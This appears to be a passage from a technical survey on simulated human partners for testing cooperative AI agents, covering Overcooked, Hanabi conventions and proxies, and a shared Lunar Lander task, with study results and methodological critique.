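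The main advantage of a planner is that it can simulate cooks in kitchens where nobody has recorded people playing. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) used a simulated cook with adjustable settings, either fitted to human games or chosen by hand, to generate games in 40 kitchens. The study treated this cook's behavior as the ground truth for other models to learn, so it did not check whether people would behave the same way in the new kitchens.

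### Tests for unusual situations

To examine finished agents, Knott and colleagues borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check how a program handles specific unusual inputs. Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right action seems obvious and records how often the agent takes it within a time limit. The team could not leave the choice of situations to an adversary with full control of the partner, since it could simply block the serving counter. They chose them by hand instead, partly by watching trained agents and playing with them. The tests are of three kinds:

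- **State tests** present an unusual kitchen in which the right action does not depend on the partner. For example, the agent needs a plate and one is lying on a counter, or there is an unlikely number of objects on the counters.
- **Partner tests** present a partner whose behavior determines the right action. For example, the partner insists on delivering a soup while the agent is blocking the way.
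- **Memory tests** present a partner whom the agent can recognize only by watching for a while, such as one who has stopped playing or acts at random. The agent should take over the partner's jobs.

The team trained agents for four new kitchens and ran each test 50 times from several starting positions. No trained agent scored above 65 percent. The simulated people took the tests too, and the table below shows their results. The last column is their average score in ordinary games with 20 other simulated partners.

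| Simulated cook | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests | Ordinary games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 72 points |
| Planner fitted to human games | 81% | 74% | 53% | 78 points |
| Planner at its most capable | 86% | 95% | 75% | not reported |

The clone and the fitted planner did about equally well in ordinary games, but the planner did far better in unusual situations, as expected if clones become unreliable outside their recordings. This suggests that a planner is the safer test partner in such situations, because the clone may cause many of the failures itself. However, the study gives no scores for real people on these tests. The tests also reward sensible planning, which the team built into the planner, so they show that it is competent but not that it plays like a person.

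The most capable planner has almost no memory, yet it passed three quarters of the memory tests. An agent can therefore pass many of them without recognizing its partner, so a high score is only weak evidence that it adapts.

### When test scores and average scores disagree

Knott and colleagues also measured each trained agent's average score with the 20 simulated partners, ten clones and ten planners. This average often led to a different conclusion from the unit tests. For example, agents whose training games started from situations that had come up between people did better on almost every kind of test. But their average score stayed the same if they had practiced with clones and fell if they had practiced with planners. A designer who looked only at the average would have rejected a change that made the agents more reliable in unusual situations.

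The opposite happened with a mixed population of ten clones and ten planners. Its test scores were about the same as with 20 clones, but its average was considerably higher. The whole increase came from one of the four kitchens. The average probably rose because half of the partners used to calculate it were planners, so an average score with simulated partners depends heavily on which partners the tester includes.

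Planners were less useful than clones as training partners. Agents that practiced with 20 clones did better than agents that practiced with one, both on the tests and on average. Practicing with a population of planners instead of one made no difference or made the agents worse. Knott and colleagues did not expect this, and suggest that the planners varied too much for the agent to learn to handle them all, whereas the clones differed only in their random starting points.

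Population size may matter as well as variety. Scores improved slowly as the population of planners grew, up to 500, the largest size the team tried. Twenty cooks, even very different ones, may be too few for an agent to learn how to recognize a new one.

### Variety in training and in testing

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) uses a small signaling game to show why variety makes training difficult. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob can guess the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong, or opt out and score zero. They play 16 rounds, and Bob learns the true number after each.

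Each Alice has one of 24 possible codes. If the codes are equally common, a Bob who ignores what he has seen will guess right a quarter of the time and lose half a point per round on average, so he does better to opt out every time. A Bob who remembers can work out the code within a few rounds and earn points for the rest of the game. But to learn this in training, he has to make guesses that will probably lose points, remember the answers and use them later. Opting out is much easier to learn, and a training run can get stuck on that strategy. In the experiment, a single agent trained with many Alices settled on a fixed compromise.

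The team sorted training partners into groups, trained a specialist for each group, and chose among the specialists during the game by inferring what the partner intended to do. When they increased the number of training partners in Counter Circuit from 5 to 75, both the single agent and the set of specialists improved, but the specialists improved more. The test partners were 25 new simulated cooks, so the result shows that the method makes better use of variety but doesn't show that it works better with people.

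Testing doesn't require this compromise, because the agent is already trained and plays each partner separately. An odd partner can't make the agent worse with everyone else, as it could during training, and adds only computing time and perhaps a false alarm. Designers can therefore test with a much wider range of partners than they train with, as long as they check afterward whether any real people behave like the partners that cause failures.

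Variety among simulated partners is also weak evidence that they cover the ways real people play. Zhang and colleagues compared four populations of training partners by putting the members of each in the same situations and measuring how much their choices differed. The team's own population, trained across many kitchens, varied least on average, yet the agent trained with it scored highest with people. That agent also practiced in many kitchens and learned to predict what would happen next, so the result doesn't show that less variety is better. But the measure only compares simulated cooks with one another, so a population could score highly on it and still contain no cook who behaves like a person.

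### Partners from a generative model

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tried to get more variety out of a limited set of recordings. They trained an encoder to compress the record of a game into 16 numbers, *z*, that represent a player's style, and a decoder to predict the player's next action from *z* and the game so far. The designer can then draw a new *z* at random and have the decoder play in that style. This produces partners that fall between the recorded ones or combine their habits.

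The recordings can come from people, from simulated cooks or from both. To make a model of simulated cooks more human, the team encoded some human games, calculated their average style *z̄*, and drew new styles from a normal distribution around it:

*z* ~ N(*z̄*, I)

They also adjusted the model itself with the human games. Only the center of this distribution comes from people. The spread, I, is the standard one that the model uses for simulated cooks. That may be good enough for training, but in a stress test, how often a style appears would reflect this assumption instead of how common the style is among people.

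The team had 80 people play with nine agents in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a new version of it with both onion and tomato soup. The table shows the average scores. "Direct" means the agent trained with the simulated cooks themselves or, for human games, with a clone. "Generated" means it trained with new partners from a generative model of the same data.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Two soups, direct | Two soups, generated |
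|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| Self-play agents that score badly with one another | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Self-play agents rewarded for varied choices | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human games | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Varied-choice agents plus human games | – | 91 | – | 93 |

Fictitious Co-Play did worse than the clone in both kitchens, the reverse of the 2021 result. Self-play agents rewarded for varied choices beat the clone in Counter Circuit but lost to it in the kitchen with two soups. So whether variety can replace human data seems to depend on the kitchen and on how the designer creates the variety. Human data may matter more in kitchens where people can want different things, such as the one with two soups.

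A generative model cannot produce behaviors that are missing from its training data. None of the self-play agents that score badly with one another used tomatoes, and neither did the partners generated from them. Both agents trained from this population did poorly in the kitchen with two soups.

The trial also exposed a weakness in tests that use clones. In Counter Circuit, the agent trained on both varied-choice agents and human games did no better than the clone-trained agent when the test partner was a clone, but with people it scored 91 and the clone-trained agent scored 54. Liang and colleagues explain that an agent trained with one clone can exploit the quirks of another, so they did not use clones to judge clone-trained agents. The training and test clones were made from different games but by the same method.

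*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) compared a new agent with an older one in a smaller trial. The new agent did better in all five kitchens, both with a clone and with the 19 people who completed the trial. The clone therefore ranked the agents correctly, but it gave the wrong impression of which kitchens they did well in. With the clone, the new agent earned 150 points in Cramped Room and 113 in Asymmetric Advantages. With people, it earned 118 and 198. The older agent showed the same reversal. A designer who used the clone's scores to decide which kitchen needed work might have chosen the wrong one.

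### Habits that last

People often make the same mistake repeatedly. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. The standard noisy-choice model of planning, Boltzmann rationality, gives every sequence of actions a probability that grows with its total reward:

P(sequence) ∝ exp(β × total reward)

Here β plays the same role as the precision λ in quantal response. If the goal is known, this model still expects the short route on the fifth day, because past choices have no effect on its prediction. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same formula to whole policies, a policy being a complete set of habits for every situation:

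P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

Each simulated person draws one policy and keeps it, so an observer can learn about that person's habits from their past actions.

Suppose a quarter of cooks usually take the long way around a counter, the rest usually take the short way, and everyone departs from habit on one trip in ten. Overall, 30 percent of trips go the long way. After seeing a new cook take one long trip, an observer who knows about the habits should put the chance that the next trip is also long at 70 percent. After two long trips, that chance rises to 87 percent, while the prediction of a model without habits stays at 30 percent however many long trips the cook takes.

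Like mistakes concentrated in a few people, lasting habits make some rare failures common. The chance that any given five trips are all long is about one in seven with habits, compared with about one in 400 without them.

Laidlaw and Dragan cannot list every possible policy, so they train a neural network to turn a list of random numbers into a policy. The training favors policies that score well and differ from one another. It requires the game's rules and reward, but no data from human games. To predict a particular person's actions, they train a second network on thousands of simulated games to infer a player's later actions from earlier ones.

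They tested the model on recorded games between people in three kitchens. It predicted people's next actions nearly as well as a clone did, although it had to learn each person's habits during a game of less than three minutes. Neither a Boltzmann-rational model without lasting habits nor a self-play agent did better than random guessing. Quantal response may therefore work less well in a kitchen than in payoff tables, because applying the noise separately to each action can leave out most of what makes people predictable there. Slowness may be part of the reason. In the planner that Knott and colleagues fitted to human games, the average chance of pausing at any timestep was 60 percent, and a model that assumes people hurry toward their reward will not predict those pauses.

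Agents trained with simulated people who had lasting habits did better than agents trained with simulated people who didn't, but only when a clone took the person's place in the test. No people played with these agents. The model also assumes that people want what the game rewards. It would treat a cook who insists on tomato soup as making a mistake that loses a lot of reward. With a high β, the simulated population would include very few such cooks, even if many real people disliked onions.

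### Failures that people also cause

None of these studies ranks partner populations by how many of the failures each population reveals also occur with people. The comparison by Wang, Zhang and colleagues comes closest, but it ranked training methods by their agents' overall performance. A population could produce the correct ranking and still reveal the wrong failures, much as the clone did with the two kitchens.

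There is some informal evidence. Carroll and colleagues noticed similar behavior when self-play agents played with clones and with people, though they present these observations as speculation. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that its agents stop making progress in Cramped Room when a person leaves plates on several counters. They stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up an onion and put it down. A participant in the trial by Liang and colleagues complained that a clone-trained agent ignored the onions the participant had put on the counter.

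These failures match the state tests that Knott and colleagues wrote, so at least some of the tests describe things that people do. The match is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction would be, because Knott and colleagues already knew that the 2019 agents could fail when there were extra plates on the counters, and they wrote their tests partly from such experience.

A direct comparison would be fairly easy in Overcooked, because a game can start from any position. A tester could collect 50 failures found with clones, 50 found with planners and 50 found with self-play partners, and add 150 situations in which the simulated pairs succeeded. People would then take over the partner's role in all 300 without knowing which were which. Without the successes, an agent that fails with people everywhere would make every population look accurate. If ten people played each situation for half a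 minute, the experiment would take 25 hours of play. The 73 participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues spent about 40 hours in total, so a comparison of this size is feasible. The comparison could also include partners written by language models.

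## Levels of reasoning and human conventions in Hanabi

Unlike Overcooked players, who can see the whole kitchen, Hanabi players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from partners who can. The rules allow few hints, so experienced players agree on conventions that give a hint more than its literal meaning. A realistic test partner for a Hanabi agent has to know these conventions, which is hard to achieve with models that start from a player who acts at random.

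The deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one stack per color, from 1 up to 5, and earns a point for every card in the stacks, so a perfect score is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and losing the third ends the game, usually with a score of zero. To give a hint, a player names a color or a rank and must point out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and discarding a card restores one.

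In a perfect two-player game, the tokens allow about 30 hints at most. Naming the color and the rank of 25 cards one at a time would take 50 hints, so players often have to play a card without knowing exactly what it is. Suppose the green stack stands at 1, and a player learns that one of their cards is green. If they can see no other green cards, theirs could be any of the nine that remain, and only the two green 2s can be played. If the player takes the hint literally, playing the card will fail 78 percent of the time. But if the partners have agreed to name a color only when the card can be played, the play is safe.

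### Other-Play and the ten levers

In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play to remedy the private conventions that self-play produces. In a game that illustrates the method, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of the first nine levers gives 1 point, and matching on the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but the choice may differ between runs, so agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Other-Play chooses the tenth lever, which scores 0.9 every time because it is the only one both players can identify without agreeing on labels beforehand.

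Other-Play finds the tenth lever by reshuffling the identical levers between training games, separately for each partner, so a habit such as "pull the third lever" stops working. Colors in Hanabi are also interchangeable, so the method reshuffles them in that game. The average score with agents from other training runs rose from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their own cards they could play.

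The team then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Even with the Other-Play agent, they lost all three lives in 45 percent of games.

Level-k reasoning cannot avoid the lever problem this way. A level-0 player pulls levers at random, so a level-1 player expects 0.1 from each of the nine levers and 0.09 from the tenth. It picks one of the nine arbitrarily, and all higher levels copy it. Two separately trained hierarchies will usually pick different levers. The approach also failed when Hu and colleagues tried it in Hanabi. After ten levels, their level-k agents averaged 6.54 points with copies of themselves and 2.05 with agents from other runs. A cognitive hierarchy of five levels did no better.

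### Training all levels at once

Level-k reasoning worked much better in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022). The level-0 player chooses among the legal moves at random, so its hints carry no intention. A level-1 agent trained with it can learn to use only what hints literally reveal. A level-2 agent can then learn to give useful hints to the level-1 agent, and higher levels build on this.

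When the team trained the levels one after another, for 24 hours each, every level adapted too closely to the finished agent below it. Level 5 averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. It lost all its lives in about 20 percent of games with agents from other runs, compared with 0.4 percent with its training partner. Training all five levels at the same time, for 24 hours in total, almost closed the gap. Level 5 then averaged 23.47 with its training partner and 23.16 with level-4 agents from other runs.

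The improvement comes from practicing with partners who are still learning. Every agent starts out acting almost at random and becomes more consistent as it trains. A level-3 agent therefore plays with many versions of the level-2 agent, from beginner to expert, and sees a wider range of situations. These versions also use the same hint in different ways, so the level-3 agent cannot rely on a private meaning and has to use the literal one. To check this second explanation, Cui and colleagues trained a model to infer hidden cards from the actions of a level-1 agent. The model did worse when the actions came from many stages of the agent's training than when they came only from the finished agent.

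Simultaneous training only partly explains the better results. Even the levels that the team trained one at a time averaged 17.17 points with agents from other runs, far more than in the 2020 attempt, so other implementation details must also have mattered.

### Off-belief learning

An ordinary level-1 agent expects its partner to keep acting at random and not use hints, so it has little reason to give them. In the simultaneous hierarchy, pairs of level-1 agents from different runs averaged only 4.55 points.

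Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, solved this problem by treating the past and the future differently. Their agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed base policy, π₀, but it plans on the assumption that all future moves will come from the policy it is learning, π₁. The value of an action *a* is

value(*a*) = Σ P(*d* | past moves came from π₀) × (expected score if the player takes *a* and both then follow π₁, given *d*),

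where the sum runs over all possible arrangements *d* of the hidden cards. The agent then chooses by the quantal response formula with a high precision.

If π₀ is random, past hints carry only their literal content, but the agent still gives hints because it expects its partner to act on them. Two such agents average 20.92 points. This score is a useful benchmark for how well a team can play without any conventions.

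Level 2 uses level 1 as its base policy, level 3 uses level 2, and so on. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner has been playing sensibly, so if the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner saw a reason to avoid it. Hu and colleagues proved that each base policy determines a single next-level policy. Separate training runs should therefore produce the same policy, and in practice they nearly do.

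### Scores with a clone of human players

Cui and colleagues also tested the agents with a clone they had trained on 208,974 games from the website Board Game Arena. The table shows average scores with three kinds of partner. The "best response" row is for an extra agent that practiced with all the levels during the simultaneous training, mostly with levels 4 and 5.

| Agent | With a copy | With other runs | With the clone |
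|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Level-k, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, all levels at once | 21.65 | 21.42 | 14.59 |
| Level-k, all levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.00 |
| Level-k, all levels at once, plus best response | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

Other-Play agents scored higher in cross-play than the level-k agents trained one level at a time, but much lower with the clone. Other-Play reshuffles the colors, which prevents only conventions that depend on particular colors. Its agents tend to mark a playable card by naming its rank, and they averaged only 4.05 points with a partner who marks playable cards by color.

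The cognitive hierarchy did worse than level-k, although a noisy version of it was the recommended model of human choices in payoff tables. Cui and colleagues suggest that even the hierarchy's highest-level player trains mostly with weak players, whose unreliable responses make giving hints less worthwhile. A more realistic mixture of players can therefore provide worse training partners.

The last column shows only how well these agents play with one particular clone, since no people played with them. The top three scores are within a point of one another, and another partner could easily reorder them. Off-belief learning beat the best-response agent by 21.78 to 17.62 with a partner that hints mostly colors, but lost by 14.46 to 17.01 with one that hints mostly ranks. Other-Play's score of 8.55 does not contradict the 15.75 it earned with the board game club, because Hu and colleagues let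 those players keep their points after losing all three lives, whereas such games count as zero with the clone.

### How much people read into hints

All these results concern levels as a way to train agents. Whether levels also describe people is a separate question, which requires a measure of how people use hints. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, compare how often plays fail with how often they should fail if hints meant only what they literally say:

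convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

For every card played, the researchers count the arrangements of hidden cards that fit the hints and the visible cards, and calculate the share in which the play would fail. For the green card above, that share is 78 percent. If players made many such plays and none failed, the gap would be 78 percentage points.

The researchers proved that, over many games, the gap is zero if the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. This assumes a fair shuffle and no outside information, such as a chat. A positive gap therefore shows that the partner's choices revealed more, but not that the two players share a convention, because a partner who likes to hint at playable cards also produces a gap. An agent that plays only cards it is sure of has a gap of zero, whatever its partner does.

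In 425 games between people on hanab.live, 31.4 percent of plays were expected to fail based on literal information, but 5.3 percent did, a gap of 26.2 points. In games among simple rule-based agents, the gap was −0.6 points. For more than four fifths of these agents' plays, the information they had already guaranteed that the card would fit.

People read extra meaning into hints even when the hints carry little beyond their literal content. Fukushima and colleagues reanalyzed 2,040 games in which people played with one of three agents, drawn at random for each game. Two of the agents chose hints to prompt a particular action from the person, while the third, Outer, just gave informative hints. With all three agents, people played cards that should have failed about 40 percent of the time, based on the hints' literal information. The actual failure rates were 14 and 18 percent with the first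 two agents and 34 percent with Outer. The difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different agents.

A test with cautious rule-based partners would miss this failure, because they would never take the risk. Partners from the higher levels of off-belief learning can reveal it. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, paired level-5 agents with level-1 agents, whose hints carry little beyond their literal content. When the level-5 agents played a card right after a color hint, they failed 13 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent when paired with copies of themselves. The mixed pairs scored 19.33 on average, less than two level-1 agents score together. A designer could therefore test an agent with partners from successively higher levels, which read more into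 its hints, and look for the level at which the agent's scores start to fall.

### Hints that point to a different card

The convention gap of the off-belief agents rises with each level, from 1.6 points at level 1 to 12.4, 16.9, 19.9 and 21.7 at levels 2 through 5. People have a larger gap than any of these agents, at 26.2 points, even though they scored lower, averaging 18.5 points per game compared with about 24 for level 5.

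Fukushima and Puphal broke the gap down by situation to see where people differ from the agents. In one common situation, where a player plays a card immediately after the partner names its color, the gap is 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level 5. On the conventions that people and agents share, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

The largest differences come from indirect hints, which point to one card but get the partner to play another. Suppose all five stacks are at 1, and a player learns that one of their cards is a 3. No 3 can be played yet, so the hint seems useless. Players who know the convention conclude that they must also hold the missing 2 in an agreed position, such as their newest card. They play that card immediately, although no hint has pointed to it. Without the convention, the chance that the newest card is a 2 would be only about 29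 percent, before allowing for the cards in the partner's hand.

Color hints can also work indirectly. In 193 cases, people responded to a color hint by playing a card that no hint had pointed to. A color hint must point out every card of its color, so the card they played must have been a different color. Based on literal information alone, 69.6 percent of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.7 percent did. Fukushima and Puphal match this pattern to the "finesse", a convention that players on the site teach one another.

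About 4 percent of people's plays, or a little less than one per game, follow a hint about a different card, compared with about 0.5 percent of level 5's. For such plays after a color hint, level 5's gap is 13.7 points, while people's is 61.3. The way the levels are built may explain the difference. Each level interprets hints as the level below would have meant them, and the lowest level's hints have no intended meaning. If no level uses a hint about one card to point to another, nothing leads the next level to interpret hints that way.

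### Why no mixture of levels fits

Fukushima and Puphal also tried to estimate people's depth of reasoning. They described people's gaps in 20 situations as a weighted average of the gaps at levels 1 to 5. The weights came from a Poisson distribution with parameter τ, as in a cognitive hierarchy. The researchers preregistered the method and allowed τ to be as high as 8.

The estimate ran to the upper end of this range because people had a larger gap than every level in 16 of the 20 situations, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest component. It is therefore not a reliable measure of depth. The fit improved greatly when the researchers added a constant of 14.3 points in those 16 situations, but some improvement was inevitable because they had chosen the situations where people exceeded every level. In the remaining four situations they could estimate τ, at 4.27, but they decided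 on this analysis only after seeing the data.

The gap measures how much meaning players get out of hints, whether they reasoned it out or were taught it, so these results do not show that people reason more than five steps ahead. The players come from a community that publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers. Even pairs who were almost strangers had a gap of 22.1 points, so most of the conventions must come from outside the partnership. A player who has learned the finesse can apply it as a rule without working out why it makes sense. People who play casually with friends may have a much smaller gap.

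The agents' levels also differ from those of a cognitive hierarchy. A level-3 player in a cognitive hierarchy believes that others reason less than it does and will keep doing so, whereas a level-3 agent in off-belief learning assumes the lower level only for past moves and expects its partner to play as well as it does from then on. Even if the fit had succeeded, its τ would therefore not be comparable with the values of about 0.5 to 1.5 from payoff tables.

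A hierarchy built on random play produces sensible conventions, but it cannot draw on those that a community has invented and passed on. Off-belief learning does not require a random base policy, so a designer could start from a player who already follows those conventions. The rules for that player would have to come from people's written guides or recordings of their games.

### What a small clone keeps

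Clones learn from recordings, so they might pick up taught conventions. To test this, Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 two-player games between people. The clone was so unreliable that every game it played with a copy of itself ended with a score of zero, so they paired it with a level-5 agent for 500 games and measured the gap on the clone's own plays.

| Situation | People's gap | Clone's gap |
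|---|---|---|
| Newest card, right after a hint about its color | about 52 | 59.9 |
| Right after a color hint about a different card | 61.3 | −5.7 |
| Right after a rank hint about a different card | 41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, never hinted | 48.8 | −32.0 |
| Older card, never hinted | 43.2 | −17.6 |

The clone reproduced the common convention but not the rare ones. It still played cards that no hint had pointed to, but at the wrong moments. When it played its newest card without having received a hint about it, the play failed 95.5 percent of the time.

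Too little data is an obvious explanation. Plays after a color hint about a different card make up about 1 percent of the plays in the recordings, so the clone was trained on roughly 450 examples. Clones of level 5 reproduced that level's pattern of gaps more closely when trained on more games, with a correlation of 0.84 from 1,858 games and 0.97 from 20,000.

Some of the collapse may also be due to the clone's partner, level 5, which almost never gives indirect hints. Even a perfect copy of a human player would look for a finesse that level 5 had not intended, play the wrong card and lose a life. People did much the same in the games with the three agents. When they played cards that no hint had pointed to, 84 percent of the plays failed, compared with the 72 percent expected from literal information alone. In games between people on hanab.live, only 22 percent of such plays failed.

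Fukushima and Puphal compared the human clone with an equally small clone of level 5. With the same partner, the level 5 clone largely kept level 5's conventions. That partner was itself level 5, however, so it could interpret the level 5 clone's conventions but not the human clone's. A fairer test would separate what the human clone has learned from what its partner can interpret. It would take recorded positions in which a person had just received an indirect hint from another person, and check how often the clone chooses the right card.

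### The AH2AC2 proxies

The most ambitious human proxies for Hanabi come from the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2). Dizdarević and colleagues based them on 147,621 games from hanab.live, of which 101,096 had two players and the rest three. If indirect color hints are as common in these games as in the small sample the team released, the two-player games contain about 27,000 such hints, about 60 times as many as the small clone had.

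The team first trained ordinary clones, which remember the course of the game and can therefore react to what their partner has done. The clones then improved through self-play, with training that minimized

(1 − λ) × (self-play loss) + λ × (divergence from the original clone).

The self-play loss falls as the proxy learns to score more points. The divergence measures how far the proxy's choice probabilities have moved from the clone's. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3 for the four finished proxies, two for each player count.

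The choice of λ is a trade-off between playing well and playing like people. In a separate experiment with two-player agents, the plain clone predicted 67 percent of people's moves in held-out games. Without the penalty (λ = 0), self-play training reduced this accuracy to 33 percent, and the resulting agent played badly with the clone. With λ = 0.2, accuracy was 63 percent, and none of 5,000 games ended with a score of zero. With λ = 0.7, accuracy was 67 percent, but 113 games ended with a score of zero.

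The finished two-player proxies average almost 23 points with copies of themselves, three or four more than the clones they came from. They almost never lose all their lives, whereas the clones did so in 11 and 18 percent of games. Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways that the proxies still play like people:

- They work well with the original clones.
- They predict 63 percent of people's moves in held-out two-player games, compared with about 67 percent for the clones.
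- They give hints about as often as people do, and know about as much about the cards they play.
- In one game that the team examined move by move, they followed the community's conventions in 88 percent of moves, and most of their errors looked like human confusions between two conventions.

These checks suggest that the proxies handle common situations well, but none could detect the loss of a rare convention. Plays that follow a hint about a different card make up less than 1 percent of all moves in the released games, so a proxy that got them all wrong would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. The game the team examined contained no finesse, which is unsurprising because such plays occur only about once in two games.

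High scores also don't show that agents follow human conventions. Fukushima and Puphal prevented level-5 agents from making the type of play that contributed most to their convention gap. The average score fell by only 0.39 points, and blocking the same number of plays at random caused most of that drop too. The agents often made the blocked plays a turn later or conveyed the same meaning in another way.

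Fukushima and Puphal did not measure the AH2AC2 proxies, and their small clone is a poor guide to them. The original clones were trained on 60 times as much data and may have learned the finesse. Self-play training could then have strengthened the finesse, since both partners know it and it earns points. But the training could also have replaced it with something easier, because the penalty is averaged over all situations and a rare habit barely affects it.

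The proxies probably also leave out weak play. No game in their training data ended with a score of zero. About a fifth of the 425 games that Fukushima and Puphal analyzed from the same website scored below 13, and in many of those the players lost all three lives. Self-play training then removed most of the blunders the clones still made. An agent that copes badly with a partner's mistakes could therefore do well with the proxies but poorly with ordinary players.

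A level-4 agent from off-belief learning, which never saw a human game, averages 21.04 points with the two-player proxies. An agent that practiced with a clone of the full data set averages 22.59. If 22.59 is close to the best possible score, the off-belief agent falls only about 1.5 points short of it. The same type of off-belief agent scored 16.00 with the clone from Board Game Arena, so an agent's apparent skill with people depends heavily on which people the proxy imitates and how reliably the proxy plays. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies still need the decisive test, which is to have people play with them and compare the results with games between people.

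Until then, a designer can test for rare conventions directly. The hanab.live community has written down its conventions, so the designer can program a partner that gives a finesse whenever the rules call for one. Testing with this partner will reveal a loss if the agent ignores these hints, which testing with the levels or a small clone would miss. The recordings show roughly how often experienced players give such hints, and a few dozen games with casual players would show whether casual players use them at all.

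## Partners with human reaction times in a shared landing task

Hanabi players can think for as long as they like before giving a hint, so a Hanabi test partner needs to follow the right conventions but doesn't need human reaction times. In a real-time task, a person who knows what to do may still do it too late. Some experiments remove this problem. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), the game moved forward only after every player had acted. This kept the AI agents from benefiting from faster reactions, but it also meant the experiment could not test how they cope with a partner who reacts late.

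Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, built partners for a real-time task. They gave simulated players some of the delays and blind spots of human perception and movement, then let them learn to play as well as they could. Unlike the level-k models, which limit how far a player thinks about the other player, these partners don't think about the other player at all.

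### The best a limited player can do

The approach comes from computational rationality, the theory that people do what is best for them within the limits of their bodies, minds and surroundings. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the textbook chapter *Rationality*, illustrate it with a person looking for a command in a menu, who can read only a small part of the menu at a glance. A simulated user with the same limit might gain 100 points for finding the command and lose 1 for every wrong command it looks at. Over millions of attempts, reinforcement learning finds a good way to search. If the menu is in random order, the simulated user learns to scan it systematically without being programmed to.

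Quantal response uses a formula to add errors to a player's choices. Here the errors follow from the player's limits, so the model also predicts when they will happen, such as when the screen changes faster than the player can react. If the task changes, the designer can keep the limits and retrain the simulated player. Howes, Jokinen and Oulasvirta argue in *Towards machines that understand people* (2023) that cooperative agents need to predict how people will adapt to them, and that this method can supply the predictions.

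### Two players and one spacecraft

The task is a version of Lunar Lander, a video game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One player switches the main engine on and off, and the other fires small thrusters on the left and right sides. Neither can land the craft alone or override the other. The game runs at 50 frames per second, and a flight lasts at most 15 seconds.

Both players receive the same score. They gain points as the craft gets closer to the pad, slower and more upright, and lose 0.3 points for each frame the main engine fires and 0.021 for each frame a side thruster fires. They gain 100 points for landing between the flags and lose 100 for crashing. The penalty for landing outside the flags starts at 25 points just beyond them and rises to 100 at the edge of the screen.

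The agent controls the main engine and its partner the side thrusters. Four limits set these partners apart from ordinary agents:

- A partner sees the game late, by 80 to 110 milliseconds on average.
- Its key presses take effect another 60 to 80 milliseconds later.
- After it starts an input, it needs 120 to 150 milliseconds to recover before it can start another.
- It does not notice small changes in speed or tilt.

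The delays also vary from press to press. Most are close to the partner's average, but a few are much longer, as with human reaction times.

The fourth limit follows Weber's law, which holds that people notice a change only if it is large enough relative to what they are already seeing. For speed, the smallest noticeable change is

threshold = max(0.02, *w* × last noticed speed),

where *w* is between 7 and 11 percent. If *w* is 10 percent and the partner last noticed a speed of 0.5, it goes on seeing 0.5 until the true speed reaches 0.55 or drops to 0.45. A slow change therefore goes unnoticed at first but not forever. A similar rule applies to tilt, with smaller thresholds when the craft is nearly upright. The filter has a gap, which Simmons and colleagues acknowledge: the partner still sees exactly how fast the craft is turning, so it could work out a tilt that it is not supposed to notice.

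To create a partner, the team draws four random numbers. Three set its average delays, and the fourth sets how precisely it perceives both speed and tilt. The partner then learns to fly from scratch, alone and in control of all the engines, for up to 2.5 million frames, or about 14 hours of play. The team made 45 such partners for training and 50 more for testing.

### Energy distance

To find out whether the limits make partners more human, Simmons and colleagues had 20 people each fly the craft alone ten times. Then 45 limited partners and 45 agents without limits flew from the same starting positions. The team described each player by 22 features, such as how long they held each key and how upright the craft was at the end, and compared the groups by their energy distance:

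distance = 2 × E|*X* − *Y*| − E|*X* − *X*′| − E|*Y* − *Y*′|

Here *X* and *X*′ are two random members of one group, *Y* and *Y*′ are two random members of the other, and E is the average. The first term measures how far apart the groups are, and the other two subtract the variation within each group.

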